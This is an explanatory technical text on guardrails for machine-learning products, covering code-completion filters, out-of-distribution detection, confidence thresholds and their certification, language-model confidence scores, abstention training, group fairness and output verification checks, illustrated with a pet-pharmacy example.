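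Acceptance is also a flawed target because it favours short suggestions. People are more likely to accept these because they contain less that could be wrong, but they also save less work. Mozannar and colleagues took 164 programming problems, cut off the correct solution at every possible length, and used a model that predicts acceptance to choose the best piece. When the prompt already contained at least one line of the solution, the chosen piece ended within the first fifth of the solution in over 60 of the problems, and it was a single token in at least 40.

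### Live tests at JetBrains

GitHub later added a minimal version of this method to Copilot. The most detailed figures from live use come from JetBrains, a company that makes code editors. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 31% of the completions the company's model generated reached the screen, since the code had often changed by the time they were ready. Programmers accepted 31% of those shown, so about nine in ten of the completions generated were not accepted.

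JetBrains trained two classifiers. The *trigger* decides whether to run the model, using 120 measurements such as typing speed. The *filter* decides whether to show a finished completion, so it is an output guardrail and, despite its name, not a filtering model in Ameisen's sense. The company ran A/B tests comparing users who had the classifier with users who didn't. The changes below are relative to users without it, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

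| Classifier and language | Users | Acceptance rate | Cancellation rate | Share of code written by completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, Java | 278 | +46.5% | −36.7% | −9.6% (n.s.) |
| Filter, Python | 205 | +32.9% | −15.5% (n.s.) | −14.0% (n.s.) |
| Filter, Kotlin | 157 | +47.6% | −35.0% (n.s.) | −13.9% (n.s.) |
| Trigger, Kotlin | 3,511 | +2.7% | −4.5% | −2.4% |

Hiding a completion removes it from the denominator of the acceptance rate, so the filter can raise the rate while the tool does less for its users. The last column suggests that this may have happened. None of the three falls is significant, so there may have been no change, but the samples were small enough that a fall of 20% would also be hard to rule out. All three changes are in the same direction, and de Moor and colleagues also found a fall in tests on past data, so it is more likely than not that the filter hid some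 completions that people wanted. Part of the effect may come from a few fixed rules that JetBrains applied along with the filter, such as hiding code that doesn't compile.

The trigger had a far larger test and much smaller effects, partly because both groups already had the filter. JetBrains had set the trigger's threshold to stop about 20% of completions, but the number generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues think that users changed how they worked, which created more occasions for a completion. If the trigger stopped 20%, the number of occasions must have risen by about 8%, since 0.862/0.8 is 1.08. A team that estimates its savings from old logs will miss this increase, so the fall in total model calls during a live test is the safer number for the break-even formula.

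It isn't clear whether the 13.8% fall was statistically significant. The results table marks non-significant results with an asterisk, and this one has none. But according to the text, the trigger "did not significantly reduce the number of generations", where "significantly" may only mean "by much".

JetBrains also ran into a problem that affects any classifier trained on users' reactions. Once a trigger or filter is running, users can't react to the completions it blocks, so new training data contains only what the old classifier let through. To collect unbiased data, the company has to switch the classifiers off. Turning off the filter seriously annoys users, so the filter's training set is much smaller than the trigger's.

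### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

All of these classifiers need a record of what happened when the model ran. A new product has no such record, and an old one has none for situations that haven't come up. An *out-of-distribution detector* needs only the main model's training data. It scores how unusual each input is compared with that data, and the product blocks inputs that score above a threshold. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning (2026)* gives the usual rationale, which is that neural networks tend to do well on data like their training data and worse on anything else.

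Models make more errors on novel inputs on average, but novelty doesn't reliably predict whether a model will get a particular input wrong. A model that reads scanned prescriptions might misread a familiar-looking scan because a speck of dust landed where a decimal point would go. It could also read a prescription on bright pink paper perfectly, even though no image in its training data was pink. A detector that correctly identified novel inputs would pass the first scan and block the second, and both decisions would be wrong.

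Another problem is that many real detectors don't measure novelty very well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines the two most common kinds, both of which rely on a classifier trained to sort familiar inputs into classes.

One kind measures distance. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, *z*, before it picks a class. The detector finds the average list *μ* for each class *c*, and a matrix Σ that describes how the numbers usually vary. The distance to the nearest class is then

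min over *c* of (*z* − *μ*<sub>*c*</sub>)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*<sub>*c*</sub>),

which counts a difference as large if it is large compared with the normal variation. The trouble is that the network has only learned features that help it tell its own classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. It had never needed any feature that separates dogs from cats, so the dogs landed among the cats. The detector's AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

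The other kind uses the classifier's uncertainty, for example by blocking inputs for which no class gets a high probability. This repurposes a confidence score to detect unfamiliar inputs, and it confuses them with ambiguous ones. Many photos in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, contain several objects, so a classifier rightly gives no single label a high probability. In tests, such detectors separated these ordinary photos from photos of classes absent from the network's training data with an AUC of only about 0.6.

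The study also tested 14 image models with each threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed too. If 50 of every 1,000 requests to a product were unfamiliar, a detector with those rates would block about 48 of the 950 familiar requests but fewer than 20 of the 50 unfamiliar ones.

In one of the study's worst results, a language model let through over 95% of the sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection it wasn't trained on. It had been trained on other pairs to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The model failed to detect that the SNLI pairs were new, but this may matter less for a guardrail than it seems to, because SNLI has the same task and the same three possible answers. The model could probably get many of the pairs right, so blocking them all would have been a mistake.

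It therefore helps to distinguish the kinds of change that make an input unfamiliar. In a *covariate shift*, the right answer is still one the model can give, as with pink paper or a photo from a different hospital's scanner. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that it is often better to make the model cope with such inputs than to flag them. In a *semantic shift*, the input belongs to a class the model doesn't have, like a Bengali numeral given to a reader of Western digits. Novelty does imply error here, because every answer the model can give is wrong. Unfortunately, there is also the least reason to expect a detector built from the model's own features to work on these inputs.

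The obvious remedies have limited benefits. Training the model to be unsure about a collection of strange images improved detection on most of the semantic-shift tests, but cut accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift by more than 10%. Bigger models trained on more data do better, but the improvement is slow. In a hard comparison, a detector using the largest model's features had an AUC below 0.95, even though it was trained on examples of both the familiar and the unfamiliar images.

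Another option is to add a class for "anything else". Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, because they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Filtering models also learn from examples of what to block, so they will probably catch errors like those in their training data and miss new kinds.

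A detector can work better if it combines several signals and the team checks it against real failures. *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction (2026)* studies a model for managing computing resources that takes eight measurements as input. The inputs on which the model failed were distributed differently from the training data on all eight, so the failures were not random. But the ranges overlapped, and no threshold on a single measurement reliably separated failures from successes. The paper concludes that a detector has to combine the measurements.

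Distance and uncertainty scores usually come from the last layers of the main model, so the product has to run most or all of the model to get them. They can prevent a bad answer from going out, but they don't save the time that a separate filter would. To save time as well, the team needs a smaller network or a simple statistical check that works directly on the input.

Detectors may be more useful for watching traffic as a whole than for judging single requests. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems (2025)* recommends looking for shifts in the overall distribution as well as individual odd inputs, and notes that such a shift can be a reason to retrain both the model and the detector. The pharmacy can learn very little from one strange prescription. But if the share of strange prescriptions doubles in a week, a large clinic may have changed its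 template, and someone can check fifty of the new prescriptions by hand to see whether the model still reads them correctly.

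## Withholding answers when confidence is low

After the model answers, a guardrail can withhold the answer if its confidence score is below a threshold. The team has to choose the threshold and find a score that ranks wrong answers below right ones.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a right answer is worth *v*, a wrong one costs *c*, and the fallback is worth *u*. If an answer is right with probability *p*, giving it is worth *pv* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. The product should give it if that is at least as much as the fallback is worth:

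*pv* − (1 − *p*)*c* ≥ *u*.

Adding *c* to both sides gives *p*(*v* + *c*) ≥ *u* + *c*, so the product should answer when

*p* ≥ (*u* + *c*) / (*v* + *c*).

With *v* = 1, *c* = 9 and *u* = 0, the threshold is 0.9. One wrong answer cancels out nine right ones, so the model has to be right nine times in ten to break even.

The threshold should be higher when the fallback is better. If one of the pet pharmacy's pharmacists can reply within minutes, the fallback might be worth 0.5, which raises the threshold to 0.95. At 3 a.m., the fallback might be an apology that leaves the customer worse off, worth −1, which lowers the threshold to 0.8. For a drug where a wrong dose is worth −99 instead of −9, the threshold is 0.99 even if the fallback is worth 0.

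This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), in different units. The usual modern version assigns a loss of 0 to a right answer, 1 to an error and *d* to a rejection. The system answers when its most likely label has a probability above 1 − *d*. Compared with a right answer, an error loses *v* + *c* and the fallback loses *v* − *u*. Dividing the second by the first gives *d* = (*v* − *u*)/(*v* + *c*), which is 0.1 in the first example, so the threshold is again 0.9.

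The system doesn't need the exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the rejection cost is 0.2, the system only needs to determine whether the probability is above 0.8, because the decision is the same at 0.88 and 0.96. The rejection cost can also vary with the input, as in the general version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), so the pharmacy can use different thresholds for different drugs.

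Raising the threshold prevents fewer and fewer errors for each answer withheld, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) notes in discussing Chow's results. Answers with a confidence of 0.9 are wrong 10% of the time, so raising the threshold slightly above 0.9 prevents about one error for every ten more answers withheld. At 0.99, it prevents about one error for every hundred.

### Choosing a point on the risk–coverage curve

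Choosing a value for *c* is often hard. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that the consequences of errors and rejections may be measured in different units, such as a sick dog and ten minutes of a pharmacist's time. A team can avoid converting between them by limiting selective risk and answering as many requests as it can within that limit, or by setting a minimum coverage and making the risk as low as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that the best policy in all these cases is to answer when the probability of an error is below some cutoff and decline when it is above.

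The cutoffs can be very different, though, and the risk–coverage curve shows why. To draw the curve, the team runs the model on questions with known answers, sorts the answers by score and counts the errors, starting from the highest score. The table shows the results for the 1,000 questions in the earlier example, with invented figures for the other levels of coverage. In the last column, a right answer counts as 1, a wrong one as −9 and a withheld one as 0.

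| Answers given | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Errors in the added batch | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 400 | 40% | 4 | 1.0% | 4 of 400 | 360 |
| Best 600 | 60% | 14 | 2.3% | 10 of 200 | 460 |
| Best 800 | 80% | 40 | 5.0% | 26 of 200 | 400 |
| All 1,000 | 100% | 120 | 12.0% | 80 of 200 | −200 |

A team with a 5% limit on selective risk would give 800 answers. But the last 200 are wrong 13% of the time, and with this scoring an answer isn't worth giving if it is wrong more than 10% of the time. Those 200 answers lose 60 points in total, even though the overall error rate stays within the limit because the first 600 are much more accurate. A team that can estimate its gains and losses should use them to set the threshold, and treat a risk limit as a second condition.

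The curve also allows a fair comparison of two systems. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical models. Model A attempts only 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while Model B attempts 80% and gets 90% right. Of all questions, Model A answers 0.05% wrongly and 4.95% correctly, while Model B answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. These figures don't show which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because Model B might also be 99% accurate on its most confident 5%. The fair test is to compare selective risk at the same coverage. Researchers also use the area under the whole curve, where lower is better, but for a product that will run at 60% to 80% coverage, the rest of the curve matters little.

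Recalibrating the confidence scores usually doesn't change the curve, because the answers stay ranked in the same order. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* attributes the gap between a real curve and an ideal one to five sources of error, and concludes that calibration alone can't fix ranking errors.

### Certifying a threshold on new data

An observed risk of 2.3% may be partly luck, especially if the team picked the threshold because it did well on the same data. To certify a threshold, the team calculates an upper limit, as it did for slices, on fresh questions:

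1. It chooses the threshold on one set of labelled questions and then leaves it alone.
2. It runs the product on a second set, and counts the answers given, *n*, and the errors among them, *m*.
3. It finds the error rate *p* at which *m* or fewer errors would turn up only 5% of the time.

This *p* is the Clopper–Pearson upper limit, the solution of

Σ (*n* choose *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over *i* from 0 to *m*.

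With no errors, it reduces to the calculation for the Spanish prescriptions. Suppose the second set gives the same counts as the table. For 14 errors in 600 answers, the limit is 3.6%, so the team can certify that the risk is below 5%. For 40 errors in 800 answers, the observed rate is exactly 5% but the limit is 6.5%, so the team can't certify this.

If the team tries several thresholds on the second set and keeps the best, it has to divide the 5% among them. With five thresholds at 1% each, the limit for 14 errors in 600 rises from 3.6% to 4.2%.

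The limit can still look better than it should. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) certified a guardrail designed to let through at most 15% of questions with a false premise. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the guardrail let through none of the 77 such questions in the certification set, which gives an upper limit of 3.8%. In a further test it let through 7 of 91, or 7.7%, which met the 15% target but was about twice the 3.8% limit. Wagner also repeated the whole procedure on 100 random splits of the data for each model. The resulting certificates were fairly trustworthy, since at most 3.8% of them failed on the test questions, but only 45 to 55 of the 100 splits produced one.

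All of this assumes that future requests resemble the certification set.

### Where a language model's confidence score comes from

An image classifier gives each label a probability, but a language model gives one to each token. The team therefore needs a score for the whole answer, which it can get in several ways.

The confidence measure that takes the least extra computation is the average of the logarithms of the token probabilities. The model has already calculated these probabilities, although some companies don't reveal them to customers. The average depends on wording as well as content. If a model assigns a high probability to one dose but splits it between "50 mg" and "fifty milligrams", both answers score lower. The method also fails when a question rests on a false assumption, because the model answers it as fluently as any other. Wagner tested five models with 2 to 14 billion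 parameters on 1,000 questions from a Reddit forum, half of them with a false premise. The AUC for telling the two kinds of question apart was between 0.49 and 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the model. The product can ask for a percentage, or it can show the model its own answer in a new chat, ask whether the answer is correct, and read off the probability of "yes". Researchers call this second score P(True), and it takes one more short call. The usual problem is overconfidence. In Moon (2026), *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, most of the confidence levels stated by small open models were near the maximum. Asking the model whether the question itself is sound works little better. When Wagner tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for those with a false premise.

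A team can correct overconfidence if it has labelled examples. Moon tested P(True) with a threshold of 0.75 on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3, using a scale where declining every question scores 0. With the raw confidence scores, the result was −0.887. Recalibrating with 100 labelled questions raised it to −0.042, with 200 to +0.023, and with 2,540 to +0.036, so a few days of labelling made a harmful guardrail slightly useful.

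A third approach is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Simple matching treats "50 mg" and "fifty milligrams" as a disagreement, so researchers developed *semantic entropy*, which first groups the answers by meaning. If a share *p*ⱼ of the samples falls in group *j*, the entropy is −Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ. When all ten samples agree, it is 0. If seven say 5 mg, two say 10 mg and one says 50 mg, it is about 0.80, and if all ten differ it is 2.30. Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and grouping the answers takes more, often by another model.

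Checking whether repeated answers agree doesn't catch false things the model has learned, because the model will give the same wrong answer ten times, with an entropy of 0. As with other confidence scores, this check can also block correct answers when a question has several of them.

The last common method is a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal numbers whether its answer will be right. Training one requires a set of answers marked right or wrong and access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have. Once trained, a probe takes almost no compute to run. But it may learn superficial features of its training questions. On a standard test called SelfAware, Wagner's probes detected unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. A classifier given only the words in each question reached 0.87, because the unanswerable questions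 were on different subjects and used different vocabulary. On the Reddit questions, where that shortcut hardly worked, newly trained probes scored between 0.69 and 0.73.

Zhang and colleagues compared token probabilities, P(True), semantic entropy and probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. Token probabilities were the weakest. Probes were the most consistent, although semantic entropy did best in some cases. A team with access to its model's internal activations should probably start with a probe. Without that access, sampling several answers to measure semantic entropy is worth the extra computation when errors have serious consequences.

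### Separating wrong answers from unanswerable questions

A low confidence score can mean that the model doesn't know the answer or that the question has no answer. In a July 2026 paper, Wagner measured the two separately. On the SelfAware dataset, confidence based on token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but it was similar for wrong answers and replies to unanswerable questions. A probe for answerability picked out the unanswerable questions but could hardly distinguish right from wrong answers to the rest.

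The paper therefore uses two thresholds, and the product answers only if both scores are high enough. The guardrail was allowed to let through at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the wrong answers to answerable ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two thresholds kept 75% of the correct answers, while a single threshold on answer confidence kept 31%. To stop enough of the unanswerable questions, the single threshold had to be so high that it also blocked most of the correct answers.

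These shares come from only 16 correct answers, so they mean 12 kept against 5. A single score that a small model learned from both signals kept 13. The main advantage of separate thresholds is that the team can report each risk separately. They also let the product say "I don't know" in one case and "that question seems to rest on a mistake" in the other. The 50% limit on wrong answers is also very lax. Wagner couldn't certify a stricter one for any model, partly because each certification set contained only about 20 wrong answers.

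The guardrail withheld answers to many more sound questions when the questions were more natural. On the Reddit questions, it was certified to let through at most 15% of false premises for four of the five models, but it then answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions.

Instead of withholding an answer, a model can point out the question's false premise. When Wagner told Llama-3.1-8B to do so, it objected to 74% of the false premises but also to 57% of the sound questions. When it got that instruction only if the probe's score was low, it objected to 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. Only about a quarter of the questions in the original collection have a false premise. At that rate, using the probe would raise the share of objections that were justified from about 30% to 50%.

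### Training the model to decline

Instead of checking answers from outside, a team can train the model to say "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues, writing in October 2026, asked why this often seems to work better. They noticed that a trained model can have a lower selective risk for two reasons: it may answer better, or it may be better at choosing which questions to decline. If *k* is coverage and *r*₀ is the error rate of the original model when it answers everything, then

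selective risk = *r*₀/*k* − *A* − *D*(1 − *k*)/*k*.

*A* is answering ability, the net number of errors that training turned into correct answers, divided by the number of answers given. *D* is distinguishing ability, the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. In the 1,000-question example, *r*₀/*k* is 12%/0.8, or 15%. An outside filter doesn't change any answers, so *A* is 0. Of the 200 withheld answers, 80 were wrong, so *D* is 40% and the last term is 10%. The selective risk is therefore 5%. If training had also corrected a net 16 answers, *A* would be 16/800, or 2%, and the risk would be 3%.

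TruthRL is a training method that scores a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error. Averaged over nine combinations of model and question set, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL models declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. The figure was 59.5% for an outside filter using token probabilities and 84.6% for one using semantic entropy. TruthRL's remaining advantage over filtering came from better answers.

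That suggested training a model only to be accurate and filtering its answers afterwards. The table compares this approach with three kinds of abstention training, with the threshold set so that coverage is the same in every case. Both filters use a probe, and all figures are average selective risk.

| Abstention training method | With abstention training | Original model plus filter | Accuracy-trained model plus filter |
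|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Training for accuracy and then filtering lowered the mean risk by 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points, depending on the method it was compared with. The larger gains were over R-Tuning and UCPO, which did worse than a filter on the original model. The smallest gain, 1.5 points, was over TruthRL and came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before answering. On the other two models, TruthRL was better by 0.3 points on average.

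A threshold applied outside the model is also much easier to adjust than a trained tendency to decline. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL models with three different rewards for declining, and in eight of nine cases coverage (the share of questions answered) varied by less than five percentage points. Adding a filter to such a model can lower its coverage further, but can't recover answers that the model has learned not to give.

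The best case for training a model to withhold answers, rather than relying on an outside check, involves questions that lack necessary information. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) describes a problem that asks for the price of a payphone call but omits the initial rate. Reasoning models often write that the rate is missing, then assume one and give an exact price anyway. An outside check can withhold that price, but only after the model has generated thousands of tokens to reach it.

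Li and Gu gave a copy of the model a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it was not. They then trained the original, without the instruction, to match the copy's token probabilities, using only the payphone problem and ten updates. On 744 test problems in mathematics, history and science, training raised the share of unanswerable problems that Qwen3-4B declined from 47.0% to 86.1%. The instruction without training raised it to 74.8%. Training also cut the average length of the model's reasoning on unanswerable problems by more than half.

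After training, the model wrongly declined 3.2% of answerable problems, up from 0, and solved 87.1% of them, down from 90.6%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many real questions lack information needed to answer them. More than half of the test problems lacked such information. By these figures, training raises the share of requests the model handles correctly only if more than about 8% are unanswerable. It could still be worthwhile below 8% if an invented answer does more harm than a missing one.

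A team could combine the two approaches by training the model to notice missing details and using an outside threshold for facts it may not know. Training may be preferable when errors have serious consequences. Moon cites a 2025 study by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models trained for a specific penalty did better than an outside threshold when that penalty was high.

### Telling the model the scoring rule

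Writing the threshold into the prompt would be simpler. Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model that a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*. In the formula above, this sets *v* to 1, *c* to 0 and *u* to *t*, so the model should answer only if its probability of being right is above *t*.

In November 2026, Moon tested whether models follow such a rule. The main tests used 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With *t* at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. But with that line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 points, so the models responded to the wording, not to the value of *t*.

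Without the added line, abstention fell by 5.5 points as *t* rose. Some decisions were also inconsistent. On 40% of questions, one model abstained at one threshold but answered at a higher one. Even when the prompt stated how likely the model's answer was to be right, the threshold had little effect on most of these models' decisions.

Applying the threshold outside the model solved part of this problem. With recalibrated P(True), coverage fell as the threshold rose, as it should, from 46% at *t* = 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. This method clearly beat the prompt with the added line at 0.5, but there was no clear difference at 0.75.

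Frontier models seem to follow such instructions better, but not well enough. According to Moon, the four models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as *t* rose. But when *t* was 0.75 or 0.9, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

In a more recent example, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall, and had a net score of 67. The test subtracts one point per error, so the model got about 12% wrong. When it couldn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than it declined. A one-point penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. With a nine-point penalty, the same answers would score about −29, which is worse than the zero for declining every question. These are hard questions, and the model might decline more often if told about the higher penalty. But a product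 whose errors are as serious as the pharmacy's shouldn't rely on a frontier model's default caution.

### When a stricter threshold doesn't reduce errors

Raising a confidence threshold improves accuracy only if the answers it removes are less accurate on average than those it keeps. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) states that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if, for any two scores *a* < *b*, the answers scored between *a* and *b* are on average no more accurate than those scored *b* or higher. A range of scores that breaks this condition is called an *inversion zone*.

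Confident errors can create such a zone. Suppose a large clinic changes its prescription template and swaps the columns for dose and quantity. The print is sharp, so the pharmacy's model reads every new form with high confidence, but it gets the dose wrong. Raising the threshold removes lower-confidence but mostly correct readings of other prescriptions, while the wrong readings of the clinic's forms are still accepted.

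Doku argues that the cause of a model's uncertainty matters. If the model has too little data about a user or product, almost any sensible confidence score works. But if the world has changed, a score based on the amount of data can be badly wrong. For example, a film recommender may have hundreds of ratings from somebody whose tastes have since changed. In a test on film ratings split by date, when confidence was based on the number of ratings, raising the threshold made results worse three times, which was no better than abstaining at random. With scores based on disagreement between several models, or on how recent the data were, this happened only once or twice.

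A threshold can also fail when a team moves it to a new set of questions. Moon recalibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. With *t* at 0.75, the guardrail answered 29% of the questions and did worse than if it had declined them all. Going from PopQA to TriviaQA was much safer, since the guardrail erred towards caution. If a team can't get labelled examples from its own traffic, it should therefore calibrate on questions harder than those it expects.

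Changing the model can also make uncertainty measures less reliable. When Zhang and colleagues trained their models for accuracy, it rose by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points, but for Llama-3.1-8B, token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy often became much worse at identifying errors. Probes held up better because the researchers retrained them on the new model. A team should expect to recalibrate and recertify its threshold after every model update, even one that improves accuracy.

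A single threshold may be a poor choice even when nothing has changed. Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is not optimal when they contain estimation errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class. If a score of 0.9 means 95% accuracy on printed prescriptions but 70% on handwritten ones, the pharmacy could similarly set a threshold for each type. Hendrickx and colleagues note that this requires more data. Each threshold needs its own certification set, so small groups may again have too few tests.

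### Unequal effects on groups

A confidence threshold that lowers the average error rate can leave some people worse off. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) tested this on five image and text datasets in which models tend to learn misleading shortcuts. One task was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, who most need a diagnosis because they haven't been treated yet.

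As the confidence threshold rose, average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst-performing group improved much less or fell. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On a task about hair colour in photos of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose.

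Withholding low-confidence answers can lower a model's accuracy for some groups. Suppose a model relies on a shortcut that fails for a group of 100 people, and gets 40 of them right. It is unsure about 60 of them and gets 30 of those right. It is confident about the other 40, where the shortcut is most obvious and most misleading, and gets only 10 of those right. If a threshold withholds the 60 unsure answers, accuracy for the group drops from 40% to 25%.

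Users in such a group may also get fewer answers, depending on their scores. Overall selective risk doesn't reveal either problem, so a team has to measure coverage and selective risk for each group.

A separate threshold for each group helps if the confidence scores are too high or too low but still in the right order. It can't help when confidence rises with the chance of error, as it did for the worst group in the celebrity photos. Jones and colleagues had more success by training models with group DRO, a method that concentrates on the group with the highest error rate until accuracy is similar across groups. With these models, raising the threshold improved accuracy for every group. The method requires a group label for each training example, which companies often don't collect or aren't allowed to collect.

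*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana et al., 2025) proposes withholding predictions that look unfair as well as those that look uncertain. Its method, IFAC, searches for groups that the model treats differently from otherwise similar people. It might find, for example, that the model predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but 40% of other people with the same degree. When a new case falls in a flagged group, IFAC compares outcomes for the most similar people inside and outside a favoured reference group. If the gap is large and the model is confident, IFAC withholds the prediction and passes it to a reviewer with an explanation.

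If a prediction looks unfair and the model is unsure, IFAC reverses it without human review. Lenders et al. reason that such predictions are probably wrong. That may be true on average, but a team that withholds answers because it doesn't trust the model has little reason to trust an automatic reversal. The team could send these cases to the reviewer too.

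## Checking the output before anyone sees it

A confidence threshold lets through any wrong answer that the model gives with high confidence. A check on the answer itself may still catch it. GOV.UK Chat has an output guardrail that checks answers before users see them. Such checks range from rules in ordinary code, which are almost never wrong about what they test but test very little, to a second language model, which can check nearly anything but makes mistakes of its own.

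### Format and range

A format check compares the output with a written description of an acceptable output. The pharmacy's prescription reader, for example, has to return a drug, a number and a unit. Ordinary code can confirm in almost no time that all three are there, that the pharmacy sells the drug, and that the dose is in the range vets normally prescribe.

If the largest normal dose is 100 mg, the check stops a reading of 500 mg where the vet wrote 50.0 mg and the model missed the decimal point. But it passes a reading of 20 mg where the vet wrote 10 mg, because 20 mg is also a normal dose.

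A correctly formatted output can still be wrong. *GhostCite* (2026) asked language models for academic citations in JSON, a format that programs can read. About 91% of the 22,800 replies were well-formed, but half of the 331,809 citations in them were invalid. The strictest format check allows only outputs from a fixed list, such as the replies Google vetted in advance for Smart Reply, but a fixed list is too limited for most products.

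### Tests that run the result

A product can test some outputs directly, by compiling code that a model has written and running it on examples with known results, or by redoing the model's arithmetic. If a customer's dog weighs 10 kg and the vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, a line of code can multiply the two and stop any reply that gives a dose other than 50 mg. This catches wrong doses that a range check would pass because they look ordinary.

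Such a test can't detect errors in its inputs. If the customer gave the weight in pounds and the software took it as kilograms, the calculation will confirm a dose more than twice as high as it should be. Code can also pass every test and still fail on a case nobody thought to test.

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a paper linked to the software company FlowX, describes a method that searches the source document for each value in the answer, allowing approximate matches, and checks that related values are arithmetically consistent. The method combines the results into one score and compares it with a threshold, so even a fairly mechanical check can involve a judgement about how strict to be.

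Having a language model write tests can save time, especially if every request is different, but the tests may reject many good results. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. The programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. When they didn't accept a valid solution, they usually marked it as a failure rather than crashing or giving no verdict. They did best on tasks that involved calling other software, where they accepted 79% of valid solutions on average, compared with 40% on coding tasks. Even the best model's checks would block about three good results in ten, so developers should test them on known good results before letting them block anything.

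### Comparing an answer with its sources

Many chatbots retrieve documents and then write an answer based on them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A source check tests whether the retrieved text supports the answer. The method in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) splits the answer into separate claims and compares each with short, overlapping pieces of the text. It then checks each claim again against the whole text, in case the support is spread across several pieces.

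A source check can catch details that the model added without basis and statements that contradict the source. But *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) points out that a claim can be supported by the given evidence and still be false. If the pharmacy's leaflet contains an outdated dose, an answer that repeats it will pass the check.

The check also has to test whether the source supports the claim, not just whether it is relevant. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, with a link to a calculus textbook. The book covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a comparison of commercial products, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources, and all of Gemini's came with retrieved text. These figures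 exclude questions designed to expose gaps in the documents. Requiring a source for every answer would have stopped almost none of these errors.

Whether a passage supports a claim is often debatable, and automated checkers disagree about it. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five checkers on the same AI-written answers about scientific papers. The checkers called anywhere from about 3% to about 18% of the citations unsupported. Much of the difference came from false alarms. On examples labelled by people, the strictest checker accepted only 25% of the supported claims, while the most lenient accepted 90% of them but also 46% of the unsupported ones. In a comparison of three checkers on 300 sentences, another checker accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that one had flagged.

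Goo and colleagues also set a threshold that caught 90% of unsupported citations in a test where the wrong passages were easy to spot. On harder examples, where the passage was on the right topic but didn't support the claim, the same threshold caught 37%. Resetting the threshold on examples that resemble real errors can restore the 90%, but people then have more flagged citations to review. A team that builds its test set by pairing claims with random passages will probably overestimate how many real errors its checker catches.

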